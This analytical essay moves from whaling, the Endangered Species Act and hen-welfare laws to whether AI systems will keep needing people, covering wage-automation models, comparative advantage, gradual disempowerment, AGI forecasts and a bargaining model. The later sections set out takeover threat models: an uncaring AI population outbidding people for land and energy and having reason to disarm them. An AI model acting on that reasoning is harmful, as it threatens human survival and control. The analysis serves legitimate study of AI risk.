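The argument about work doesn't apply to the snail, since no arrangement would make it useful to work with. The argument about disability applies more widely. If helpless people have rights because their lives can go well or badly, it is hard to see why pigs should have none. A follower of Hume could reply that people can treat pigs very well out of humanity, and even pass laws to protect them, without calling it justice. The pigs' protection would then depend largely on how reliably people act humanely, which is an empirical question.

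### The race for whales

People wanted whales for their oil, which factories turned into soap and explosives, and later into margarine. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the biologist Sidney Holt describes how the Antarctic hunt grew from 14,000 whales killed in the 1927/28 season, when 17 factory ships took part, to more than 40,000 three seasons later, when there were 41. This produced more oil than buyers wanted, the price collapsed, and Norway's fleet stayed home the next year.

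The companies then agreed to limit production so that the price would recover, and catches fell by about a third. The cartel was bad for people who bought soap but good for whales. It didn't last. Unilever, which both produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, broke with the cartel, and Germany and Japan sent fleets of their own. In 1937/38 the whalers killed 46,000 whales.

The companies had measured their quotas in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each species yielded. One blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Governments kept the unit when they set an Antarctic limit for the first seasons after the war. Norway proposed 16,000 units a year, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000. They settled on Norway's figure without knowing how many whales there were.

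In 1946 governments signed a treaty that created the International Whaling Commission to set catch limits. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993), a history by the commission's secretary, explains why this went badly. The treaty barred the commission from dividing the limit among countries or companies, so every fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the limit was reached, in what whalers called the "Whaling Olympics".

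A captain who spared a whale only left it for someone else. He also had reason to hunt the rarest kind, because a blue whale gave about twice as much oil as a fin whale for roughly the same effort. The catch limit covered all the species together, so it did not protect blue whales as they became scarce. When too few were left to be worth a voyage, crews hunting fin whales could still shoot any blue whale they met. In 2004 the biologist Trevor Branch and two colleagues estimated that Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 before the hunt to about 360 in the early 1970s.

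Rivalry was only part of the problem. In 1962 the five countries whaling in the Antarctic agreed to divide the catch, which removed the reason to race. They still would not accept the cut that the commission's scientists recommended the following year. The commission needed a three-quarters majority to change a limit, so the whaling countries could block a cut, and any government that lost a vote could lodge an objection and ignore the result.

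Even a single owner of all the whales might have wiped them out. The mathematician Colin Clark showed why in 1973. Suppose a whale is worth $10,000 and the population grows by 4 percent a year. An owner who leaves 100 whales alone has four more next year, worth $40,000. An owner who kills all 100 and puts the million dollars in a bank at 8 percent earns $80,000 in the same year. Someone who cares only about money would therefore kill them all, unless the last whales cost too much to find. People needed whale oil for half a century, and that need nearly wiped out the blue whale.

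### How the killing mostly stopped

By the 1960s whalers were running out of large whales, and vegetable oil and petroleum products could replace whale oil for most uses. Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling during that decade. Meanwhile people in rich countries had begun to care about whales for their own sake. A recording of humpback songs became a bestseller in 1970, and a United Nations conference in 1972 called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling.

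The commission first tried a milder approach, dropping the blue whale unit in 1972 and beginning to set limits for each species. In *USA Gets Tough on Whales*, a report from the Washington meeting that decided on the change, Fitter wrote that the next quota was still far too high and that the American government was losing patience. From 1975 the commission worked out how many whales each population could lose every year without shrinking, allowed whalers at most 90 percent of that, and banned hunting of the most depleted populations. But nobody could count whales well enough. The estimates varied a lot from year to year, and by the early 1980s the scientists could hardly agree on any catch, which strengthened the case for a halt.

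The commission also had new members, and campaigners encouraged countries to join. Any government could do so, even if its country had never hunted whales, and each had one vote. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season, and most of the countries in favour had no whaling industry.

Japan's objection to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling would have left it free to continue. But American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of any country that undermined the commission, and Japan's fleet caught a lot of fish off Alaska. Japan withdrew its objection and stopped commercial whaling in 1988, although it went on killing whales under an exception for science. The United States had used some of its leverage over Japan to protect whales, which had none of their own.

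The ban has worked reasonably well. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell to about 450 in the 1950s and had recovered to about 25,000 by 2019. Antarctic blue whales are increasing too, but there are still only a few thousand. Norway resumed whaling in 1993 under its old objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts in its own waters. In most recent years the countries still whaling commercially have killed fewer than a thousand whales between them. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by campaigners led by the Environmental Investigation Agency, notes that most member states have kept voting against new quotas.

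Protecting whales did cause some people serious hardship. Commercial whalers had left few bowhead whales off Alaska, and in 1977 the commission banned all hunting of them there. The countries that voted for the ban did not depend on bowhead meat, but Alaska Native villages had lived from the hunt for centuries. According to Gambell, scientists had been concerned since 1972, but the American government had not told the villagers. The villagers formed their own whaling commission, lobbied and went to court, and won back a limited hunt.

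Farmers kept far fewer horses once tractors could do the work. But wild whales needed nothing from people except to be left alone, so they benefited when demand for their oil ended.

### Species that somebody chose to save

Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, with the House approving the final version by 355 votes to 4. Once the government lists a species, nobody may kill or harm the animals without a permit, and federal agencies must not do anything likely to wipe the species out. Citizens can sue to enforce the law.

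Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They assumed that a listed species had a 67 percent chance of dying out within a century without protection. The average species had been listed for 25 years, so without protection about 17 percent of the roughly 1,700 species, or about 290, would have died out in that time. Only 26 had disappeared after listing, and scientists had confirmed four of those as extinct.

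The total depends heavily on the 67 percent, which comes from a general rule for endangered species and not from observing unprotected American ones. If the real risk was half as large, the number saved was too. Greenwald and his colleagues also work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which often sues the government to enforce the Act. But even if all 26 missing species are extinct, the losses are under 2 percent, and many of those species were nearly extinct before they were protected. Of the 19 that had been counted when they were listed, eight had fewer than ten individuals.

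There is better evidence on what saves a species. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates*, looked for every bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950, and could judge the outcome for 141 of them. Conservationists had intervened directly to help 51 of them, for example by killing introduced rats, putting up nest boxes or breeding the animals in captivity. Of these, 31 recovered to at least 100 individuals and six died out. Of the other 90 species, two recovered and 33 died out.

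The Mauritius kestrel was down to four wild birds in 1974. The environmentalist Norman Myers suggested abandoning it and spending the money on birds with better prospects. Conservationists tried to save it anyway, and there were several hundred kestrels by the late 1990s, though fewer than 250 in 2021.

Conservationists may have picked the species that were easiest to save, and some of the 90 may already have been gone before anyone could help, so the real effect is probably smaller than the gap. Smith and colleagues also found that laws, protected areas and publicity campaigns were not linked to recovery unless someone also did the practical work. Laws can still keep a species from falling to 50 and push governments to pay for the rat traps. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019) found that about three-quarters of the populations it examined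 had grown since the government listed them.

Endangered species get little help, and it often comes late. *Too few, too late* (2022) found that only 54 American species had recovered fully and come off the list in 48 years, partly because the government tends to list species when very few individuals are left. The law gives officials two years to decide on a listing, but according to *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (2026), they often take a decade or more. Greenwald and colleagues counted 47 species that had died out while waiting for a decision. They also cited an estimate that spending on recovery was about 3 percent of what the government's own plans required.

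How the money that does exist is spent depends on people's tastes and interests. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion the United States spends on endangered species each year goes to salmon and steelhead trout, which people like to catch and eat. The Virginia fringed mountain snail got $100 in 2020.

The situation is similar worldwide. A 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, the Nature Conservancy and Cornell University estimated that the world spent $124 to $143 billion a year on biodiversity and needed to spend $722 to $967 billion. The conservation group WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* found that monitored wildlife populations fell by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020.

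The 73 percent figure is an average of proportional changes across populations. It does not mean that 73 percent of wild animals have gone, as many readers think. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 1 and another stays at 10,000. WWF's method would report an average decline of 90 percent, although only about 1 percent of the animals have died. In 2020 the ecologist Brian Leung and colleagues found that an earlier version of the decline was entirely due to fewer than 3 percent of populations, all of them collapsing. Wildlife is in serious trouble in many places, but the headline number is a poor guide to how many animals are left.

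### Animals that people need

People depend far more on chickens than on kestrels. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, over 70 billion of them chickens. If need alone determined how people treat animals, chickens would be among the best-treated in the world.

But chickens can't refuse anything, and the farmers who own them have to compete. A farmer who is the only one to give up cages has higher costs and will lose most of the customers, who can't tell from an egg how the hen lived. Competition also shaped the birds. In a 2014 study, Canadian researchers raised chickens from several breeding lines on the same feed. At eight weeks, a line unchanged since 1957 weighed about 0.9 kilograms and a 2005 line weighed 4.2. Chickens that grow this fast often have trouble walking.

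Laws protect farm animals much less than wild ones or pets. The main American animal welfare law leaves out animals raised for food. A separate law requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs before killing them, but the government does not apply it to poultry. The European Union went further in 1999, when it banned the barren wire cages in which each hen had less space than a sheet of office paper and gave farmers until 2012 to get rid of them. Farmers could still use larger cages with a perch and a nest, and well over a third of the EU's hens were living in those a decade later.

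When one country bans a harmful practice alone, it may mostly move the practice abroad. In 1999, years before most of Europe, Britain banned sow stalls, which are crates too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn round in. Over the next decade its breeding herd shrank by more than a third, while shops imported cheaper pork, much of it from countries that still used the stalls. Disease and a strong pound also hurt British pig farmers, so the ban was only part of the cause.

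California got around this problem. In 2018 about 63 percent of its voters backed a measure that sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and bars shops from selling meat and eggs from farms that fall short, wherever the farms are. Pork producers in other states sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023.

Before the law, most shoppers in California bought eggs from caged hens. Voting for a ban while still buying the cheap eggs is less hypocritical than it looks, because one shopper acting alone, like one customer of the smoky bakery, changes almost nothing, while a law makes everybody pay extra at once.

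From about 2015, campaigners also pressed supermarkets, restaurant chains and hotels directly to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and threatened embarrassing publicity if they refused. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups behind many of these promises, reported in 2024 that companies had kept nearly nine in ten of those already due. The alliance has an interest in reporting success, but the share of American laying hens living outside cages did rise from about one in twenty in 2010 to about two in five by 2024, partly because of state laws. Companies have done much worse at keeping promises to stop using the fastest-growing chickens. Most of the American companies that set a 2024 deadline missed it, probably because slower-growing chickens cost more to feed.

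### When protection gets expensive

In nearly all these cases, somebody who cared about the animals controlled something that the people harming them needed, such as votes, purchases or a fishing ground. Legislators needed Californian voters and supermarkets needed shoppers, and the voters and shoppers used that power to help hens. Children gained in much the same way when American women got the vote. An animal's safety therefore depends on how much its protectors care about it, how much power they have and what else they want.

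Patrons are most generous when they sacrifice little. Giving up whale oil was easy once there were other oils, and banning cages was easy when it added a few cents to the price of an egg. But in 2022, 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming after its opponents warned that food would cost more. When bird flu sent American egg prices to record levels early in 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days.

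A law can keep protecting the weak after the public support that produced it has faded. Few of the members of Congress who voted for the Endangered Species Act probably expected it to stop a dam that was almost finished. But in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it did, because the Tellico Dam in Tennessee threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, and the Act made no exception for cost. Congress then created a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, partly because its members thought the project was a waste of money. In 1979 Congress exempted it anyway, in a spending bill. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers.

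For decades the committee rarely met. In 1992 it granted an exemption for logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl, but the exemption was withdrawn after protests and lawsuits. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, it voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reported that only about 51 Rice's whales are left, all in the Gulf, and that losing even one more could endanger the species. Before the exemption, federal agencies had asked the companies to take precautions such as stopping loud equipment when they spotted whales.

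Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the committee that lawsuits over the animals made it impossible for companies to plan new drilling (Nilsen 2026, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). *Trump and Hegseth*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, replied that the government had just announced a record year for offshore oil. If that is right, the whales were costing the industry little and lost their protection because fuel had become expensive for other reasons. In June a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the government's analysis of Gulf drilling because the exemption had made it pointless (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*).

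The government also weakened the general rules that year. It ended automatic protection for species newly listed as threatened, the category below endangered (ABC News, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*, 2026). It gave economic interests more weight in decisions about habitat (Stevenson, *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections*, 2026). And from September it stopped counting habitat damage as harming an animal. Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of "Harm"* quotes an official memo saying that the ban now covers only acts deliberately aimed at a particular animal. On that reading, a logger who fells an owl's nesting tree to sell the timber does not violate the ban.

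Officials could make these changes without Congress because officials had written the earlier rules. The Act itself still requires federal agencies to avoid destroying the habitat they have marked as critical, and people can still sue. By the autumn, seven lawsuits had challenged the change to the meaning of harm, including one from a group of states led by California. Two others came from the Swinomish and Puyallup tribes of Washington State, whose nineteenth-century treaties guarantee their right to fish for salmon.

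## Do AI systems need people, and how long would the need last?

Whales and hens had nothing they could withhold from people, so their safety depended on whoever cared about them. People can still withhold a lot from AI systems, because people make the chips, generate the power, repair the buildings and pay for the service. Their leverage depends on how easily machines could take over each job.

The answer also depends on whether the need is the AI system's or its owner's. A data centre needs electricity whoever owns it, but its owner also needs customers to pay for the electricity and permits to operate legally. Today's AI systems don't buy things on their own account, so people who bargain over AI are bargaining with its owners. The two needs could end at different times. If machines did all the work and still followed their owner's instructions, the owner might need nobody else. If the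 machines could also do without an owner, the owner would become a third party like everyone else.

### What people supply now

Chips would be especially hard for AI systems to make without people. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on printing machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. Robots already carry the silicon around the factories, but engineers design the process, keep the equipment running and work out why a batch has failed.

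The machines that print chips are a chokepoint, an input that the stronger side needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group. But a chokepoint gives leverage only to the people who work there, not to people in other jobs, such as hairdressers. ASML and TSMC together employ fewer than 200,000 people, who could slow down AI everywhere by refusing to work.

Data centres also need power. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, September 2026). A solar farm can run for weeks with little attention, but people still install the panels, lay the cables and repair storm damage.

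Robots do little of this kind of work. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most industrial robots repeat a few movements in one place. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001 and says its factory can run for up to 30 days without supervision, but people still design the robots, supply the parts and fix what breaks.

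Repair could matter more than anything else on the list. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of people and a population of AI systems that occasionally suffers damaging shocks. If only people can repair the damaged systems, and fewer people can repair fewer of them, AI systems that harm people recover less well from the next shock, so they do less harm and people survive. If AI systems can repair themselves fast enough, they can keep multiplying while people decline. Even in the first case, the need for repair only keeps people from dying out. They could still be treated badly, and a small skilled crew might be enough to do the repairs.

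Leaving the planet would not quickly end AI systems' need for people either. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, might build its own industry in space, where people could not easily interfere. That industry would benefit from Earth's factories, energy and equipment for most of its construction, though the AGI would aim to rely on them less and less.

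People also supply data, since AI models learned to write from text that people had written. Developers can now do without some of it. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model to reason by rewarding right answers, without showing it any human-written reasoning, although the underlying model had learned from human text. Companies still pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples to improve their models, but a finished model can keep working without new data.

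Developers report the fastest change in programming and research, where people direct AI systems and check their work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a system that can do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone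 on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

Outside researchers have been less impressed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers can make AI systems fail less often, but that the systems still fail too often for many high-stakes uses. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI-written software still depends heavily on people to judge, check and maintain it, and that companies that stop training beginners will run short of people who can do this.

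Owners need customers' money, which the machines need only indirectly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation could pay for its own growth. Workers do what machines can't, and the part of their wages they save helps to pay for more machines. An economy could therefore have very capable machines and still need its workers' savings. OpenAI still needs other people's money. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026) that the company was looking for new investors. It is hard to say how much of such money comes from wages, because companies and wealthy people also invest their profits.

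Legal authority may be the easiest need to satisfy. An AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so a person or company has to act for it. But *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that someone can already own a newsletter without doing any work to produce it. Once every step from production to sale is automated, the owner can leave the decisions to the AI system as well.

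People can also lose leverage by coming to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may keep the legal right and the physical means to turn a system off, but have no other way to operate. A bank that could run for only an hour without its AI system can't credibly threaten to stop using it. The paper suggests keeping independent backups and staff who know how to use them, and practising the changeover.

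### What a worker is worth when machines can do the job

Most people influence the economy mainly through their work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages as machines take over more of that work. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. Adding up a column of numbers needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first.

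The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. This helps workers at first. In an economy with ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, if machines can do half the tasks, that half gets 20 units of machinery per task, while the other half gets only 2 units of labour per task. Labour is scarce, so its pay is high. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, both groups of tasks get 11 units per task. Labour is no longer scarce, and a unit of it earns the same as a unit of machinery.

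In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages rose until machines could do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fell by about 85 percent. When the fall ended, one task in eleven still required people, but there were too many people for those tasks.

The outcome also depends on how fast machines advance compared with how fast the economy accumulates them. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

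- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. The economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
- If machines can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and start to recover in about the ninth year.

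These illustrations use assumed numbers. Korinek and Suh also found that workers do worse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. In that case, labour eventually stops being scarce even if automation is slow. But wages can keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Like the extra space hens got, those jobs would depend on a rule or a preference, and not on machines being unable to do them.

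Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a similar result for the long run. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that doesn't. Producing food and energy is bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are not. Once computing is plentiful, machines do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. People may still help, but their work is worth only the computing it saves.

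Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a nurse's work could earn $30 elsewhere. No employer will pay the nurse more than $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. If wages total 100 and income from computing totals 900, workers get a tenth of all income. If income from computing then grows to 9,000 while wages stay at 100, workers get about 1 percent.

Some less essential work may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) took the argument to mean that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to automate. People in those jobs would have little leverage, because nobody would lose much if they stopped. Restrepo wrote that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed."

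Wages don't have to be low in Restrepo's model. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before machines could do any of the work, because a group of them could otherwise produce things in the old way. But they would need land and energy for that. He acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources, although he expects AI to increase the supply of some of those resources.

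Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. They point out that Restrepo compares no automation with complete automation, while today's workers are somewhere in between and could lose as automation continues. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers no longer got even what their work was worth.

Thompson and his co-authors also think that people could stay cheaper than machines for a long time. By one estimate they cite, employers would still save money for decades by using people for many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The yearly gain in processors' performance per dollar also fell, from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

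One of their examples is now out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI system had scored 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the next test in the series, where the best systems had scored about half a percent in March.

People may be needed for longer in physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, often take machines far more computing than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep essential physical jobs, and a share of income, for a long time. They would keep them permanently only if computing stopped growing or no amount of it could do the work.

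### Does comparative advantage guarantee a living?

Some economists hope that people would still find good work even if machines were better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage makes this possible. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it does best compared with the other things it could do.

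In Smith's example, an AI system can provide $1,000 worth of care in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor can provide $200 worth. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. The total is $1,000 if the AI system sees the patient and the doctor stays at home, and $2,200 if the doctor sees the patient and the system does the engineering. So it makes sense to hire the doctor, even though the AI system is five times better at medicine.

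This works because computing is limited, and computing used for medicine can't also be used for engineering. Smith thought that no amount of growth would change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for its computing. It might also consider $2,000 a trivial price for a human doctor. In Restrepo's basic model, by contrast, the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level, which caps what a doctor can earn by saving computing. That level rises only if science makes computing more productive.

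Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argued later in 2024 that comparative advantage offers people no safety. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but it wasn't always worth feeding them. European settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but the land could be worth more to the settlers than the trade.

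The doctor adds $200 an hour to total output, so nobody will pay her more than that. Suppose the land and energy that feed, house and heat her would earn $300 for every hour she works if a data centre used them. The data centre's owner can then outbid her, and she can't afford to live, even though hiring her would still add $200 an hour.

The theorem guarantees only that both sides can do at least as well as they would without trading. Ricardo, the economist who developed it, had in mind countries such as England and Portugal, which could each go back to making their own cloth and wine. That was their baseline, in the sense used earlier. A doctor with no land has no baseline of this kind, and people who can't keep their land lose the one they had.

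Smith had anticipated much of this. He wrote that people and AI would compete for energy, that its price might rise until people could not afford food, and that most governments would probably step in. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had only said good jobs were possible, and he favoured some limit on the land and energy that data centres use. He and Yudkowsky disagree less about the theorem than about who would be in charge. Smith assumed that people would own the AI systems and governments could restrain the owners, while Yudkowsky was writing about systems that nobody could restrain. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, which replies directly to Smith, argues that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough.

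Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, also argued that people might not be able to live on their pay. Yet Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much better off anyway, because wages are only one source of income. If the doctor owns the land, she can rent it to the data centre for $300 and stop working. But the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 percent of the country's shares, and people who own property need someone to enforce their rights to it. The three also run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this optimistic view.

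### Why people don't trade with ants

Some think a far superior AI would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thought the comparison was wrong. Ants could do useful things, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away pests and looking for smoke inside walls. She estimated that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5. A human cleaner in America costs around $35 an hour.

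Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't explain the job or offer payment, and an ant might not be able to keep an agreement. Even a little language would let both sides gain, since people could offer ants a plate of honey for leaving the house. AI systems can talk to people, so this reason doesn't apply to AI systems and people.

Grace's argument answers the claim that the weak are too stupid to trade with, but people also need something to sell. Ants could be useful to people because they can get into places that people can't, whereas Grace acknowledged that AI systems may one day be able to do everything people do. She thought people might keep some niche uses for a while, and that even someone without skills can offer to move out of the way. An AI system that cared nothing for people would pay no more for that than it would cost to remove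 them by force, and that cost would fall as the system grew stronger.

### Governments and economies that no longer rely on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI system attacking them. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work and thought. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. A person can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers wanted to earn money by supplying it, and because somebody else needed the buyer's work.

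Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken if AI replaces workers. Strikes would no longer halt production, and consumers without wages would have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Competition would speed this up, because companies that insisted on human oversight would lose to those that didn't. Competition for customers gave American farmers the same reason to replace their horses.

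People could stay comfortable through investments or government payments, while nearly all economic activity serves purposes they didn't choose. In a worse outcome, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

States have relied on people and still treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but argue that such systems left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Collapse can take a long time. Russian serfdom lasted more than two centuries. Reliance on people seems to have limited how badly rulers treated them without making rulers treat them well. If AI ended that reliance, that limit might disappear too.

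Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared this future with oil states in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people, as governments that get theirs from oil may. Their remedies include spreading AI widely, so that individuals can use it to stay economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before this happens.

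The evidence on oil states is too disputed, and countries such as Norway and Kuwait are too different from each other, to support a firm prediction about AI. AI also differs from oil in who controls it. Oil lies under land that governments control, whereas most AI belongs to private companies, and a government that wanted to tax those companies might need voters' support. But oil rulers still needed people to serve as soldiers and police. AI might do those jobs too, so the comparison with oil may understate how much AI could reduce rulers' need for people.

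*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests giving displaced workers a small part of the rapidly growing output of AGI, which could be enough to live on if the output were huge. But workers would get this share only if those who controlled the output agreed to hand it over, and workers could no longer put pressure on them by refusing to work.

### When the need might end

Forecasts of when AI could do without people differ partly because they cover different needs. The earliest dates are for automating AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026) reported that Jack Clark gave about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic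 and OpenAI would both benefit if investors believed these dates. Even if the dates are right, the new systems would still need people to make chips and lay cables.

In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus gave August 2028 as the expected date for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one. The question about general AI also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Four years is not much extra time for physical skills, but one robot that can build a model car is still a long way from an industry that can repair itself.

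Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expect to wait much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, but it excluded physical work. The institute thinks the experts have been underestimating progress.

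Restrepo's comparison of computers with brains can be used to estimate roughly how long people would have more computing power than AI. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* cites an estimate that the world's AI computers could do about 10²² calculations per second in 2025. If a brain does 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ per second, eight billion people have between 800 and 800,000 times as much computing power. AI would catch up in about 10 to 20 years if its computing power doubled every year. This assumes software as good as the brain's, and both the brain estimate and the steady doubling could be badly wrong.

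Forecasts of when machines will outperform people can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Grace and several colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 when the question was about every task, and by 2116 when it was about every occupation.

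## What would rivalry among AI systems give people?

Whenever AI systems stop needing people, they will probably do so gradually. Mohseni measures this change with θ, the fraction of its output that an AI population could still produce without human cooperation. It ranges from 0, where the AI systems can produce nothing without people, to 1, where they lose no output if people stop cooperating.

In his model, people and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. Suppose θ is 0.6, so that if the AI population takes everything and does without people, it produces 60 units of whatever it wants. If it gives people 30 percent of the resources and they cooperate, the remaining 70 percent is fully productive and it gets 70 units. If it gives them 40 percent, it gets 60 units, the same as without them. An AI population that cares nothing for people will therefore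 never give them more than 40 percent, or 1 − θ in general. Making it ten times as capable doesn't change this limit, because both outputs grow tenfold and it then compares 600 units with 700.

AI may also make resources more useful to people. If it makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI, when they had them all. Exchange alone can give people that share only if θ is no higher than 0.8. At θ = 0.9, it can give them at most a tenth, which is worth half of what they had before.

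The limit comes sooner if keeping human workers and their institutions going takes more than 20% of the resources. If it takes 30%, no deal benefits both sides once θ passes 0.7.

Mohseni's paper and the other main paper in this section are preprints. Both analyse mathematical models, not observations of AI systems, and both disclose that AI systems helped with the mathematics.

### Being able to do damage

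People might also get better terms because they can hurt the AI population. Mohseni calls the cost of this harm γ and measures it as a fraction of what the AI population could produce at full productivity. Suppose θ is 0.9 and people could destroy power lines and data centres worth 15 units of output. Without a deal, the AI population would get 75 units instead of 90, so it would give up as much as 25 percent of the resources to avoid a fight.

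In general, an uncaring AI population can leave people above their baseline only while (1 − θ) + γ is greater than the share people need. Here the sum is 0.25 and people need 0.2, so a deal that is good for them is possible. But the AI population would be better off if people did not exist, which gives it a reason to disarm them.

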